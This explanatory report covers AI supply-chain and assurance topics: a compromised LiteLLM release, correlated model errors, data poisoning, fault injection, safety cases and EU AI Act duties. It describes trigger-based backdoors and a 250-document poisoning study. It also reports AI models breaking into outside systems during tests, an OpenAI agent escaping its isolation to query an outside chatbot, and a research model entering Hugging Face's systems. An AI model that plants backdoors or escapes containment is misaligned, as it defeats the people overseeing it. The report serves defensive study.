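PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked the files. LiteLLM puts this period at about 40 minutes. The number of victims is unknown, since one company's automated systems may download a library many times. LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute would give roughly 258,000 over PyPI's longer period, so nearly half of all installations took whatever version was newest.

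Users who had pinned an older version were safe, as were those who ran LiteLLM's official container image, which pins its libraries. PyPI recommends lock files, which record the exact version of each library and a hash of its contents. It also recommends a cooldown, a setting that blocks recent releases, such as those less than three days old. Three days would have been more than long enough in this case. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so a team needs a way to let those through.

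### Flaws that survive fine-tuning

An integrator can often adapt a downloaded model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. This changes how the model handles inputs like those examples but may leave its other behaviour unchanged. Suppose a shop downloads a model that tends to treat messages in a certain dialect as rude. If the shop fine-tunes it on 5,000 messages and none are in that dialect, the training includes no examples that would correct the bias, and a test on messages that also lack the dialect won't reveal it.

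Related models can make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared one of Meta's language models with a later model that could also read images and was based on a model related to the first. When both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. Ordinary tests miss it because they don't contain the trigger, and ordinary fine-tuning may fail to remove it for the same reason. The evidence on how long backdoors last is mixed. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, one type survived the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, but the models had at most 7 billion weights. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors persisted more often in larger models, but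 they had not planted the backdoors during the initial training.

### What 250 documents can do

Attackers can plant a backdoor in a model by data poisoning, which means placing documents where a developer will collect training data. Researchers had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data.

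Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The harmless goal was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If an attacker had to control 0.1% of the training text, as was previously assumed, they would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

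Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They trained a small Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

The study makes it unsafe to assume that a huge training set will dilute the effect of a few hundred bad documents, but it doesn't show that 250 documents could make a commercial assistant steal passwords. Producing gibberish is a simple, easily measured behaviour, and a more complex one might need more examples. The largest model tested was small by current standards. The researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic safety training, and in a related experiment further training on clean text gradually weakened it. An attacker would also have to get the documents past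 the developer's filters.

### When several services fail together

A flaw in a popular model or library can affect many products at once. Suppose three services each fail on 10% of cases. If their failures are independent, all three fail on

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1% of cases. If all their failures come from the same flaw, all three fail on 10%. Even a small overlap matters. If a shared flaw causes failures on 1% of cases and the remaining failures are independent, all three fail on about 1.07%, more than ten times as often as without the shared flaw.

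Kim and colleagues measured how often language models make the same mistakes. They compared 71 models in pairs on a set of 14,042 questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. On another question set, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. Pairs from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when the models came from different companies.

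These percentages can't replace the 0.1 in the calculation above, because they measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer, not how often both are wrong. Some of that agreement is also expected, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Still, the percentages are good evidence that buying models from three companies does not give three independent answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Part of that correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The models may also have seen some of the answers in training.

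Copies of one model add even less. For n forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent forecasters is

n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ).

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together, the ten copies were right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy, which was right 70.2% of the time.

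Correlated mistakes also weaken checks in which one model grades another. If both make the same mistake, the grader marks a wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that model judges gave inflated ratings to models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the judge's own company.

In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues asked whether shared models and data lead to outcome homogenization, in which the same people get bad results from every system they deal with. Kim and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated job market where each of 20 employers interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have got no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of them may have been unsuitable for the job.

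When the simulation also let employers fill their vacancies, the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better with a single shared model, because the favoured applicants received several offers and could choose. Employers did worst with one shared model and best with the newest model from each company. Those models made similar mistakes, but their accuracy outweighed the harm this caused.

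### The case for one well-maintained model

A shared component may also be better than anything its users could build alone, and its maintainer can fix it once for everybody. Suppose the three services replace their separate models with a shared one that fails on only 2% of cases. The failure rate falls from 10% to 2% for someone who uses one service, but the chance that all three fail rises from 0.1% to 2% for someone who tries each in turn. Sharing therefore suits labelling messages, where each customer deals with one shop, better than hiring or credit, where a rejected person needs a second opinion.

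The argument is strongest for hosted models and for libraries that products install as separate packages. PyPI stopped the malicious LiteLLM versions from spreading by blocking them in one place, while each project that had copied the pickle code had to repair it separately. Downloaded weights are harder to fix. If a publisher releases a corrected model, every integrator who fine-tuned the old one has to download the new one, repeat the fine-tuning and test the result. The publisher may not know who these integrators are.

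### Signatures and inventories

To sign a model, its publisher computes a hash of the files and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the files are the ones signed with that secret key. This check detects files altered on a download site, but does not show that the model is safe. A publisher who unknowingly trained on poisoned documents will sign a poisoned model, and someone who steals the key can sign any model they choose.

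LiteLLM has signed its container images since version 1.83.0, the first release after the attack. PyPI also supports attestations, which are signed records of how a release was published. They can show that a release bypassed the project's usual process, as the attackers' did, so they might have exposed the attack if users' software had checked for them.

Few reliable figures exist on how many model publishers sign their files or how many users check the signatures. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) notes that chat templates in open models have nothing comparable to the established standards for proving where software came from. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends signatures but points out that an adapter, a small add-on to a model, can change the model's behaviour without altering the original weights. A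 signature on the weights alone therefore doesn't cover the adapter.

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of a model's components. It can list the model's version, base model, training datasets, licence and libraries. Its main benefit is that it speeds up the search for affected components. When news of the LiteLLM attack broke, a company with complete inventories could have searched them for the two compromised versions instead of asking every team.

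Model documentation is often incomplete. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automatic tool to produce inventories, or AI bills of materials, for 97,940 Hugging Face models. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, including 20 points that every inventory earned for having the required basic fields. About 73% included a licence and 39% named a dataset. Because the researchers produced the inventories themselves, these figures measure how well publishers document their models, not how many publishers or integrators use inventories.

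Even a complete inventory lists only what its maker knows about and chooses to include. An entry for SGLang would not have shown that it contained a file copied from vLLM, and a dataset's name does not show that 250 of its documents are poisoned. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a tool that produces a signed inventory during training, with hashes of the datasets. This record gives investigators good evidence of which data the developer used, so if someone discovers a poisoned dataset, they can find the models trained on it.

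## Testing, staged release and safety cases for the whole system

An integrator who has listed every model and library in a product still has to find out whether the product is safe to use. Suppose a phone maker adds a feature that summarizes clinic messages in one line on the lock screen. One message reads, "Take your blood thinner as usual until Thursday, then stop until after your operation." If the summary leaves out the second half, the patient could bleed dangerously during surgery.

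### From the model to the product

Component evaluation tests the model by itself. The phone maker could run the model on 5,000 clinic messages and ask nurses to mark any dangerous summaries. This is an inexpensive way to compare models, but it can't reveal faults in the code around them. The phone might give the model only the first 50 characters of each message, or the lock screen might cut off a correct summary after "as usual".

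An integration test runs all the parts together, from the arriving message to the text on the screen, and could catch both faults. It should use the phones and the quantized model that customers will have, and it can include the prompt regression tests described earlier.

Mistakes in setting up a test can also let a model harm real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models' instructions described the tests as simulations, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Testers therefore need to check the test environment first, for instance by trying to reach the internet from inside it.

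### Fault injection

Fault injection means deliberately causing failures to see how the rest of the system responds. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many communication faults are too rare, timing-dependent or unsafe for testers to wait for them in a running system.

To test the phone feature, engineers could replace the model with a small program that returns an empty reply, half a sentence, or nothing for 30 seconds. In each case the phone should show the original message. The program could also return a fluent summary of another patient's message. That fault is harder to catch because the text looks normal, but the phone could check that every date and number in the summary also appears in the original.

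Several research tools inject such faults into agents. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can delay a model's response. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses seven kinds of detectable fault, including timeouts, malformed output and contradictory evidence. In a separate test, it replaces correct results with plausible wrong ones. *ReliabilityBench* also records whether retrying can help. A retry may get past a brief timeout but not a permanent change in the data format.

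Agents cope much better with tool faults that produce an error message than with bad data returned without one, because the message gives them a reason to try something else. *AgentCheck* (2026) altered the replies that tools returned to five agent configurations, with ten tests for each of twelve faults. The agents passed 92% of the tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but only about 48% of those in which it returned bad data.

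*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with faults chosen from problems reported in 1,774 public software repositories. The repositories contain tools that agents call through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface. Across 25 tasks, these faults cut the average task-completion score by 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. A model with 120 billion weights kept no larger a share of its score than one with 20 billion, so a bigger model may not make a product more tolerant of faults.

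Part of that fall was unavoidable, because about 91% of the faults in the mix were permanent, and no agent can look up a flight with a tool that never works. Bug reports also over-represent permanent faults, so the experiment is a stress test and doesn't estimate everyday performance. More useful for integrators is that in 27 of the 450 runs with faults, the agent gave a plausible answer without evidence from its tools. It also did so in 21 of the matching runs without faults. The agents therefore already behaved this way when their tools worked, but the behavior becomes dangerous when a tool fails and nobody notices.

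### Shadow runs and canary releases

Testers can inject only the faults they think of, but a shadow run, the parallel run described earlier for hosted models, uses real traffic. The new model could summarise each clinic message on volunteers' phones while the screen still showed the old model's summary. This can reveal crashes, slow replies and differences between the two models' summaries before any patient relies on the new model.

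A shadow run gives misleading results when the new version's output would have changed the data that arrives later. Suppose clinics send one reminder whenever a patient leaves a message unopened for a day. The old summaries are vague, so patients open 90% of their messages. The new ones seem complete, so patients would open only 60%. Patients still see the old summaries during the shadow run, so 1,000 messages lead to 100 reminders, compared with 400 after the release. If the new model makes a mistake on 0.1% of ordinary messages and 5% of reminders, engineers will see 6 mistakes per 1,000 ordinary messages in the shadow run and 21 after the release. The shadow run also gives them no warning that fewer patients will read the full text. Zhao and colleagues list prediction errors that depend on a system's own decisions among the open problems in their field.

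A canary release gives the new version to a small share of users, say 1%, and compares them with everyone else. Patients in the small group see the new summaries, so the extra reminders would appear in the data.

Canary groups are too small to reveal rare errors. If 1 summary in 10,000 contains a dangerous mistake and the group receives 3,000 messages, the trial has a 74% chance of including no such mistake. If one occurs, the patient may not notice it, because the summary reads well. Anthropic tried its 2025 changes on small groups first and still missed the three bugs described earlier. A canary release also exposes real people to the new version, so it should come after the other tests.

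### Monitoring and rollback

After the full release, the phone maker can keep measuring how often the model replies late, how often a summary omits a number from the original, and how many patients report an error. A runtime guardrail can act on some of these measurements automatically.

A problem can be detected quickly but still take hours to stop. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the job. With the same delay, a phone maker sending out a million summaries a day would send out about 100,000 more from a faulty version.

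OpenAI now has a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works in the software that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each researcher writing a stop function.

Rolling back to the previous version works only if that version still runs and can read any data the new version has saved. It may no longer run if a supplier hosts the model. Engineers should therefore rehearse rollback. Cloudflare can fall back to an old feature file, but a phone can't use an old summary for a new message, so it would have to show the original text. Rollback also doesn't help a patient who has already acted on a wrong summary.

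### The rule of three

Suppose the phone maker tests n messages and finds no dangerous errors. If the true error rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

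p ≈ 3/n.

To show that fewer than 1 summary in 10,000 is dangerous, the phone maker needs about 30,000 tests without an error, because the bound is 3/n for n tests. Checking that many messages would take a nurse 500 hours at a minute each. The 5,000 messages from the component evaluation, if none had an error, would show only that the rate is below 6 in 10,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same rule in drug safety, where it gives an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had.

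A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the maker would need roughly 47,000 tests. The maker has to fix the number of tests in advance. If it plans 30,000 tests but extends the run to 47,400 whenever it finds one error, a product with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000 will pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

The tests must also be independent. Running 1,000 messages 30 times each produces 30,000 results, but if errors come from unusual messages, the bound is closer to 3 in 1,000 than 3 in 30,000. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found similar problems in zero or near-zero results published by AI developers. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. A Gemini report counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. Neither number of attempts can be used as n in the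 formula. A result of "0%" reported without the number of tests is even less informative, because it may be rounded.

Repeated runs are still useful when a particular message is critical. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) warns that a prompt can show no failures in a few samples and still fail later. A message that causes an error in 5% of runs has a 77% chance of passing five runs in a row.

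After distribution shift, the bound no longer applies because the test messages don't represent the ones patients now receive. Suppose a clinic starts sending doses in tables. If these messages make up 2% of the total and the model makes a dangerous error on 1% of them, the overall rate is at least 2 in 10,000, twice the bound. The bound also stops applying when the model is updated, because the tests measured the old model. The phone maker can rerun the same 30,000 messages, but if engineers have used them to correct the new version, a clean result no longer predicts how that version will handle unfamiliar messages.

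Researchers have looked for ways to learn about rare failures from fewer tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a bad output, even if none does, and extrapolates from the highest probabilities. In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse estimates were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such estimates are useful as warnings, but a factor of ten is the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that failures on maths questions built from templates often clustered at a few specific values, which suggests where to concentrate tests. These methods don't solve the problem of the clinic's tables, because a forecast can be wrong when real use includes a rare kind of input that the tests lacked, as *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out.

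### A safety case for the message summaries

A safety case combines these kinds of evidence. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) ties the case to a specific use and operating environment, so the phone maker has to name both.

The phone maker's main claim could be that version 1 of the feature is acceptably safe for adults who receive messages in English from the clinics in its trial. The phone maker would support this claim by arguing that dangerous summaries are rare, that the phone handles a failed model safely, that patients normally read the full message before acting, and that engineers can withdraw a bad version quickly.

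| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Change that would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 summaries contain a dangerous error | Nurses found none in 30,000 randomly chosen messages | Patients will receive a similar mix of messages | A new model or prompt, or a clinic with a different message format |
| The phone shows the original message if the model fails | Fault injection with missing, late and cut-off replies | Real failures resemble the injected ones | A system update that changes how long notifications wait |
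| Patients read the full message before changing a medicine | All 200 people in a trial did so | Other patients behave in the same way | A "Done" button that lets patients dismiss messages unread |
| Engineers can withdraw a bad version within an hour | A timed rehearsal | The old version still runs | The supplier retires the old model |

The word "acceptably" also needs a number. At a million summaries a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 100 dangerous summaries a day, which few doctors would accept. The phone maker might cite the trial of 200 people. By the rule of three, at most about 1.5% of patients would act without reading the full message. That would reduce the 100 cases to at most about 1.5 a day, but only if patients read the full message just as often when the summary is wrong.

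The table also shows which tests engineers need to repeat after a change. If the phone maker adds a "Done" button, engineers need to repeat the trial with patients, but the nurses' 30,000 checks remain valid.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building a safety case while engineers develop a learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the method's six stages with an invented example, a model that finds stop signs in a driverless car's camera images.

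1. **Scoping.** Engineers start with the dangers to the whole car and work out what the model must do to limit them. They consider how many signs a careful driver might miss, how many signs the car will pass and how far it needs to brake. In the example, the model must find a stop sign in 95% of camera frames within 80 metres. It must report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.
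2. **Requirements.** Engineers translate these needs into measurements that suit a model. Here they require a score of at least 0.90 on a standard measure of object detection, and the model must keep that score in rain, fog and glare, and when something hides up to half of the sign. Experts or simulations then check that a model with this score would really meet the needs from the first stage.
3. **Data.** The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the example, the images come from Germany, so engineers remove signs that British roads don't have. They also add artificial images because the collection contains too little heavy rain. They set aside some data for the final checks, and the developers may not use it.
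4. **Learning.** Developers train several candidate models, record the reasons for their choices and test each candidate on a separate set of data. If several pass, they choose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false alarms.
5. **Verification.** Testers use the data that developers have never seen, with an emphasis on realistic but difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog at dusk. For some small changes to an image, they may be able to prove mathematically that the model's answer stays the same.
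6. **Deployment.** Engineers put the model into the car's computer and repeat the checks there. In the example, the car needs a lighter software library that quantizes the weights, which could make the model less accurate. The safety case also has to explain how engineers will monitor the model in use. They repeat this stage after every update.

The stages form a loop, so engineers who find a failure in fog during verification can go back to collect more images or reconsider the requirements. The example's 95% figure is a weakness because missing a sign in one frame matters little if the camera gets many more chances to see it, but the same fog can hide the sign in every frame.

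AMLAS covers only the learned component, so engineers need a separate safety case for the whole car. Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for models that classify or detect things, not for language models. The phone maker could still use much of it to define the dangers, set requirements, test on fresh messages and check the model on real phones. But if the phone maker uses another company's language model, it can't inspect the training data or record the reasons for the supplier's decisions.

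### Safety cases at OpenAI

At least one supplier of highly capable models, OpenAI, is working towards safety cases of its own. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

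In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for models in research, staff use and public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI strengthened its requirements after a research model escaped from its test environment in July and entered Hugging Face's systems.

The safety evidence changes from stage to stage. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI doesn't yet trust a model's training to prevent harm during research, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Staff use gives the model access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before staff use begins, engineers test how the model behaves, partly by replaying records of earlier coding work. Before the public release, they review the alerts from staff use, and outsiders test the most capable models. Staff use therefore resembles a canary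 release in which the company puts its own systems at risk. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

All this evidence is about the supplier's model, and it often covers only extreme harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with catastrophic and "systemic" risks. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. The harm from a wrong summary about a blood thinner is far below that threshold, so the phone maker still needs its own safety case.

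### Use in real products

Some large companies release changes in stages, including Google with Autopilot and Cloudflare, as described earlier. These examples show that staged release is practical at scale, but both companies chose to publish their methods, so the examples don't show how many smaller integrators use it. Fault injection seems less established for agents, since Iannillo and colleagues note that current benchmarks assume tools respond correctly and on time.

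The evidence for AMLAS consists mostly of case studies. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* states that industries "across the globe" have used the method, but does not give the number of products. The space company Craft Prospect first applied it to a simulated wildfire-monitoring mission. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applied it to an emergency braking system for pedestrians and reports that the process produces 34 pieces of evidence, which gives some idea of the work involved. For a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, the hardest part was defining unsafe treatment, which doctors, developers and safety engineers had to do together.

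The best example from actual use is a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. Paterson and colleagues report that after its deployment, people found a danger that the original analysis had missed. The system could correctly identify cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, so the team reconsidered its analysis, as AMLAS intends. None of these cases shows that products with an AMLAS safety case cause fewer accidents than similar products without one.

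### The risk of confirmation bias

People who write a safety case set out to show that a system is safe, so they may look mainly for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raised this objection in 2011. One example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record was safe anyway.

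Defenders of safety cases reply that someone independent should review them. AMLAS already requires testers to verify a model separately from its developers. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. But the Nimrod project had an outside adviser, and Haddon-Cave criticised the adviser for failing to do its job properly. Besides independence, reviewers need time, access to the evidence and the freedom to object.

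Another remedy is to write the best counter-argument next to each claim and require an answer backed by evidence. For the phone feature, a reviewer might object to the claim that patients read the full message before changing a medicine. The 200 people in the trial saw mostly correct summaries, but a summary that wrongly ends with "no action needed" gives a patient no reason to open the message. If patients therefore skip the message, the estimate of 1.5 dangerous cases a day is far too low. The phone maker could repeat the trial with deliberately wrong summaries of invented messages, or stop summarising any message that mentions a medicine.

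## Standards and laws that divide duties between supplier and integrator

An integrator's safety case shows which evidence the integrator needs, but the supplier holds some of that evidence and may not share it unless a law or contract requires it to.

Suppose a company sells hospitals a triage app. Patients arriving at an emergency department describe their symptoms on a tablet, and the app sends the text to a general-purpose language model. The model suggests an urgency level from 1 (immediate) to 5 (can wait), and a nurse makes the decision. A second company trained the model, and a third hosts it in the cloud and sells the app maker access through an API. A man with chest pain gets a 4 instead of a 2, waits three hours and suffers lasting heart damage.

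### Duties under the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, the company that puts an AI system on the market is its provider, and the organisation that uses it, here the hospital, is its deployer. The strictest duties fall on providers of high-risk systems, and the triage app is almost certainly one. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs a check by an independent assessor, called a notified body. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) explain in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that AI devices that need this check are high-risk under the AI Act.

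The app maker must therefore manage the app's risks, document its accuracy, keep logs, allow for human oversight, monitor the app after release and report serious incidents. Before it can sell the app, it also needs a conformity assessment, a formal check that the app meets the requirements.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many of them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Annex III includes emergency patient triage, so the app maker would be unwise to count on the later date. The Commission may also relax some requirements where medical device law already gives equal protection, and has until August 2027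 to do so.

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the model supplier to give integrators up-to-date information that lets them understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own obligations. The supplier may still protect its trade secrets. The supplier's duties have applied since August 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since August 2026.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information the supplier must provide, including the model's intended tasks, number of parameters, licence, input formats and release date, and the type and origin of its training data. It does not require error rates, such as how often the model misjudges chest pain, or notice before the model changes. The app maker can argue that the general duty to explain limitations covers both, but the supplier could reply that it has provided everything on the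 list.

An integrator who thinks a supplier has broken these rules can complain to the European Commission. Under the *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), complainants must identify themselves and give reasons, and the Commission promises to treat complaints confidentially. The channel covers only the rules for general-purpose models, so an integrator cannot use it to report a cloud host that withholds logs.

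### The cloud host and the written agreement

The host's duties come from a different rule, the European Commission's *Article 25*, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The July amendment added AI models to the list by name. Bertuzzi (2026) had reported in March, in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, that parliamentary officials wanted to extend the duty to model suppliers.

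In this example the app maker has a contract with the host, but perhaps none with the model supplier. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, compares two solutions. The app maker could make a separate agreement with every company in the chain, or each company could agree only with its direct customers and suppliers and pass information along. Schnurr prefers the second because an integrator may not know all the upstream companies. For example, an agent that calls a web service while it runs adds a supplier to the chain that nobody identified beforehand.

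Passing information along the chain is more practical, but the app maker then depends on the host to ask the right questions. The host sells access to many models and has less reason than the app maker to find out how one of them handles chest pain. Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25 largely leaves open what duties the companies further up the chain have to each other.

The Act requires the provider to keep logs only if they are under its control. The app maker can store the man's description, the model's reply and the model name that the API returned. It usually can't see which server handled the request or whether a filter changed it, so a routing error like Anthropic's in 2025 would show up only in records held by the host or supplier. The written agreement therefore needs to cover access to those records after an incident.

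The rules for open models are not fully consistent. A supplier that publishes a model under a free and open licence need not provide the Article 53 documentation, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. But the open-source exception in Article 25 does not cover general-purpose models. Read literally, Article 25 would require the publisher of a model that anyone can download to have a written agreement with every maker of a high-risk product that uses it, even makers unknown to the publisher. Schnurr would limit the duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, which would avoid this result but leave integrators without such a contract no right to the supplier's help.

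### When an integrator becomes the provider

The app maker is the provider of the triage app from the start, because it sells its own system. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the same is true of a company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model and sells the chatbot under its own brand.

An app maker that fine-tunes a model rarely becomes the model's provider as well. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at more than one-third of the computing power used for the original training. If the supplier used 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, the app maker would need more than 10²⁵, far more than a small company could afford. The threshold spares small companies a heavy burden, but computing power is a poor measure of risk. Fine-tuning on a few thousand badly labelled cases could make the model dangerous for triage and would fall far below the threshold. The app maker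 would still be responsible for the resulting app.

A hospital that buys a general office assistant and instructs nurses to use it for triage becomes a provider, even if it writes no code, because it has changed the assistant's intended purpose to a high-risk one. The provider's duties pass to the hospital, and the original provider must then cooperate. Since July 2026, Article 25 has specified that this cooperation includes sufficient technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, where relevant.

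The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use may be enough, and the hospital would then have to meet its own duties without the provider's help.

The answer is less clear if nurses use the assistant only to summarise patients' notes before deciding for themselves. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) discusses a similar case, in which recruiters use an assistant to summarise CVs but rank the candidates by hand. A low threshold for the assistant's influence on the decision would turn many ordinary customers into providers, but a high one would ignore the effect of a summary, which can be large if it leaves out a symptom such as chest pain.

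### One certificate, many versions

A conformity assessment covers a particular system. The provider needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not foresee in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* gives the example of a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model inside a hiring tool with a newer version. Whether the replacement is substantial depends partly on whether the first assessment anticipated it.

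The triage app's maker may not get to choose when this happens, because some suppliers promise only a few months' notice, or none, before they retire a model. With three months' notice, the maker would have to test a successor and, if the change was substantial, obtain a new assessment within those three months. EU guidance lets a maker skip tests on aspects that a change does not affect, but a new language model can affect every answer.

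Several small changes can also add up to a large one that nobody assesses. Schnurr describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. System A rates each patient's risk before surgery. System B uses the rating to suggest anaesthetic doses, and System C uses it to set alarms on the ward, with looser limits for low-risk patients. System D uses C's output to allocate beds. A's vendor then releases a planned update that makes A more accurate for elderly patients. If the update moves some of these patients from high to low risk, C's alarms become less sensitive for them, although nobody has changed C.

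Possibly no vendor has made a substantial modification, so the law may not require a new assessment of any system. Sculley and colleagues found this kind of entanglement inside one company, but here it spans four contracts. Only the hospital sees the whole chain, and as a deployer it has fewer duties than the vendors.

### Change control plans in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices obtain approval for some changes in advance. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the changes it describes without a new submission. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* traces the idea to a 2019 FDA proposal, which Congress wrote into law in 2022.

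The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan include a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. The FDA also says that the law covers all types of devices, including those without AI.

The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, updated it under a plan. The first version used only CT scans. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on the first version if these are missing. The maker published the results in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026).

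The maker ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The old version found 34 of the 83 and the new one found 37. Among the other 217 patients, the old version correctly ruled out the disease in 188 and the new one in 191. These gains could be due to chance, but the plan required only evidence that the new version was not worse by more than ten percentage points, and the new version met that requirement on both measures.

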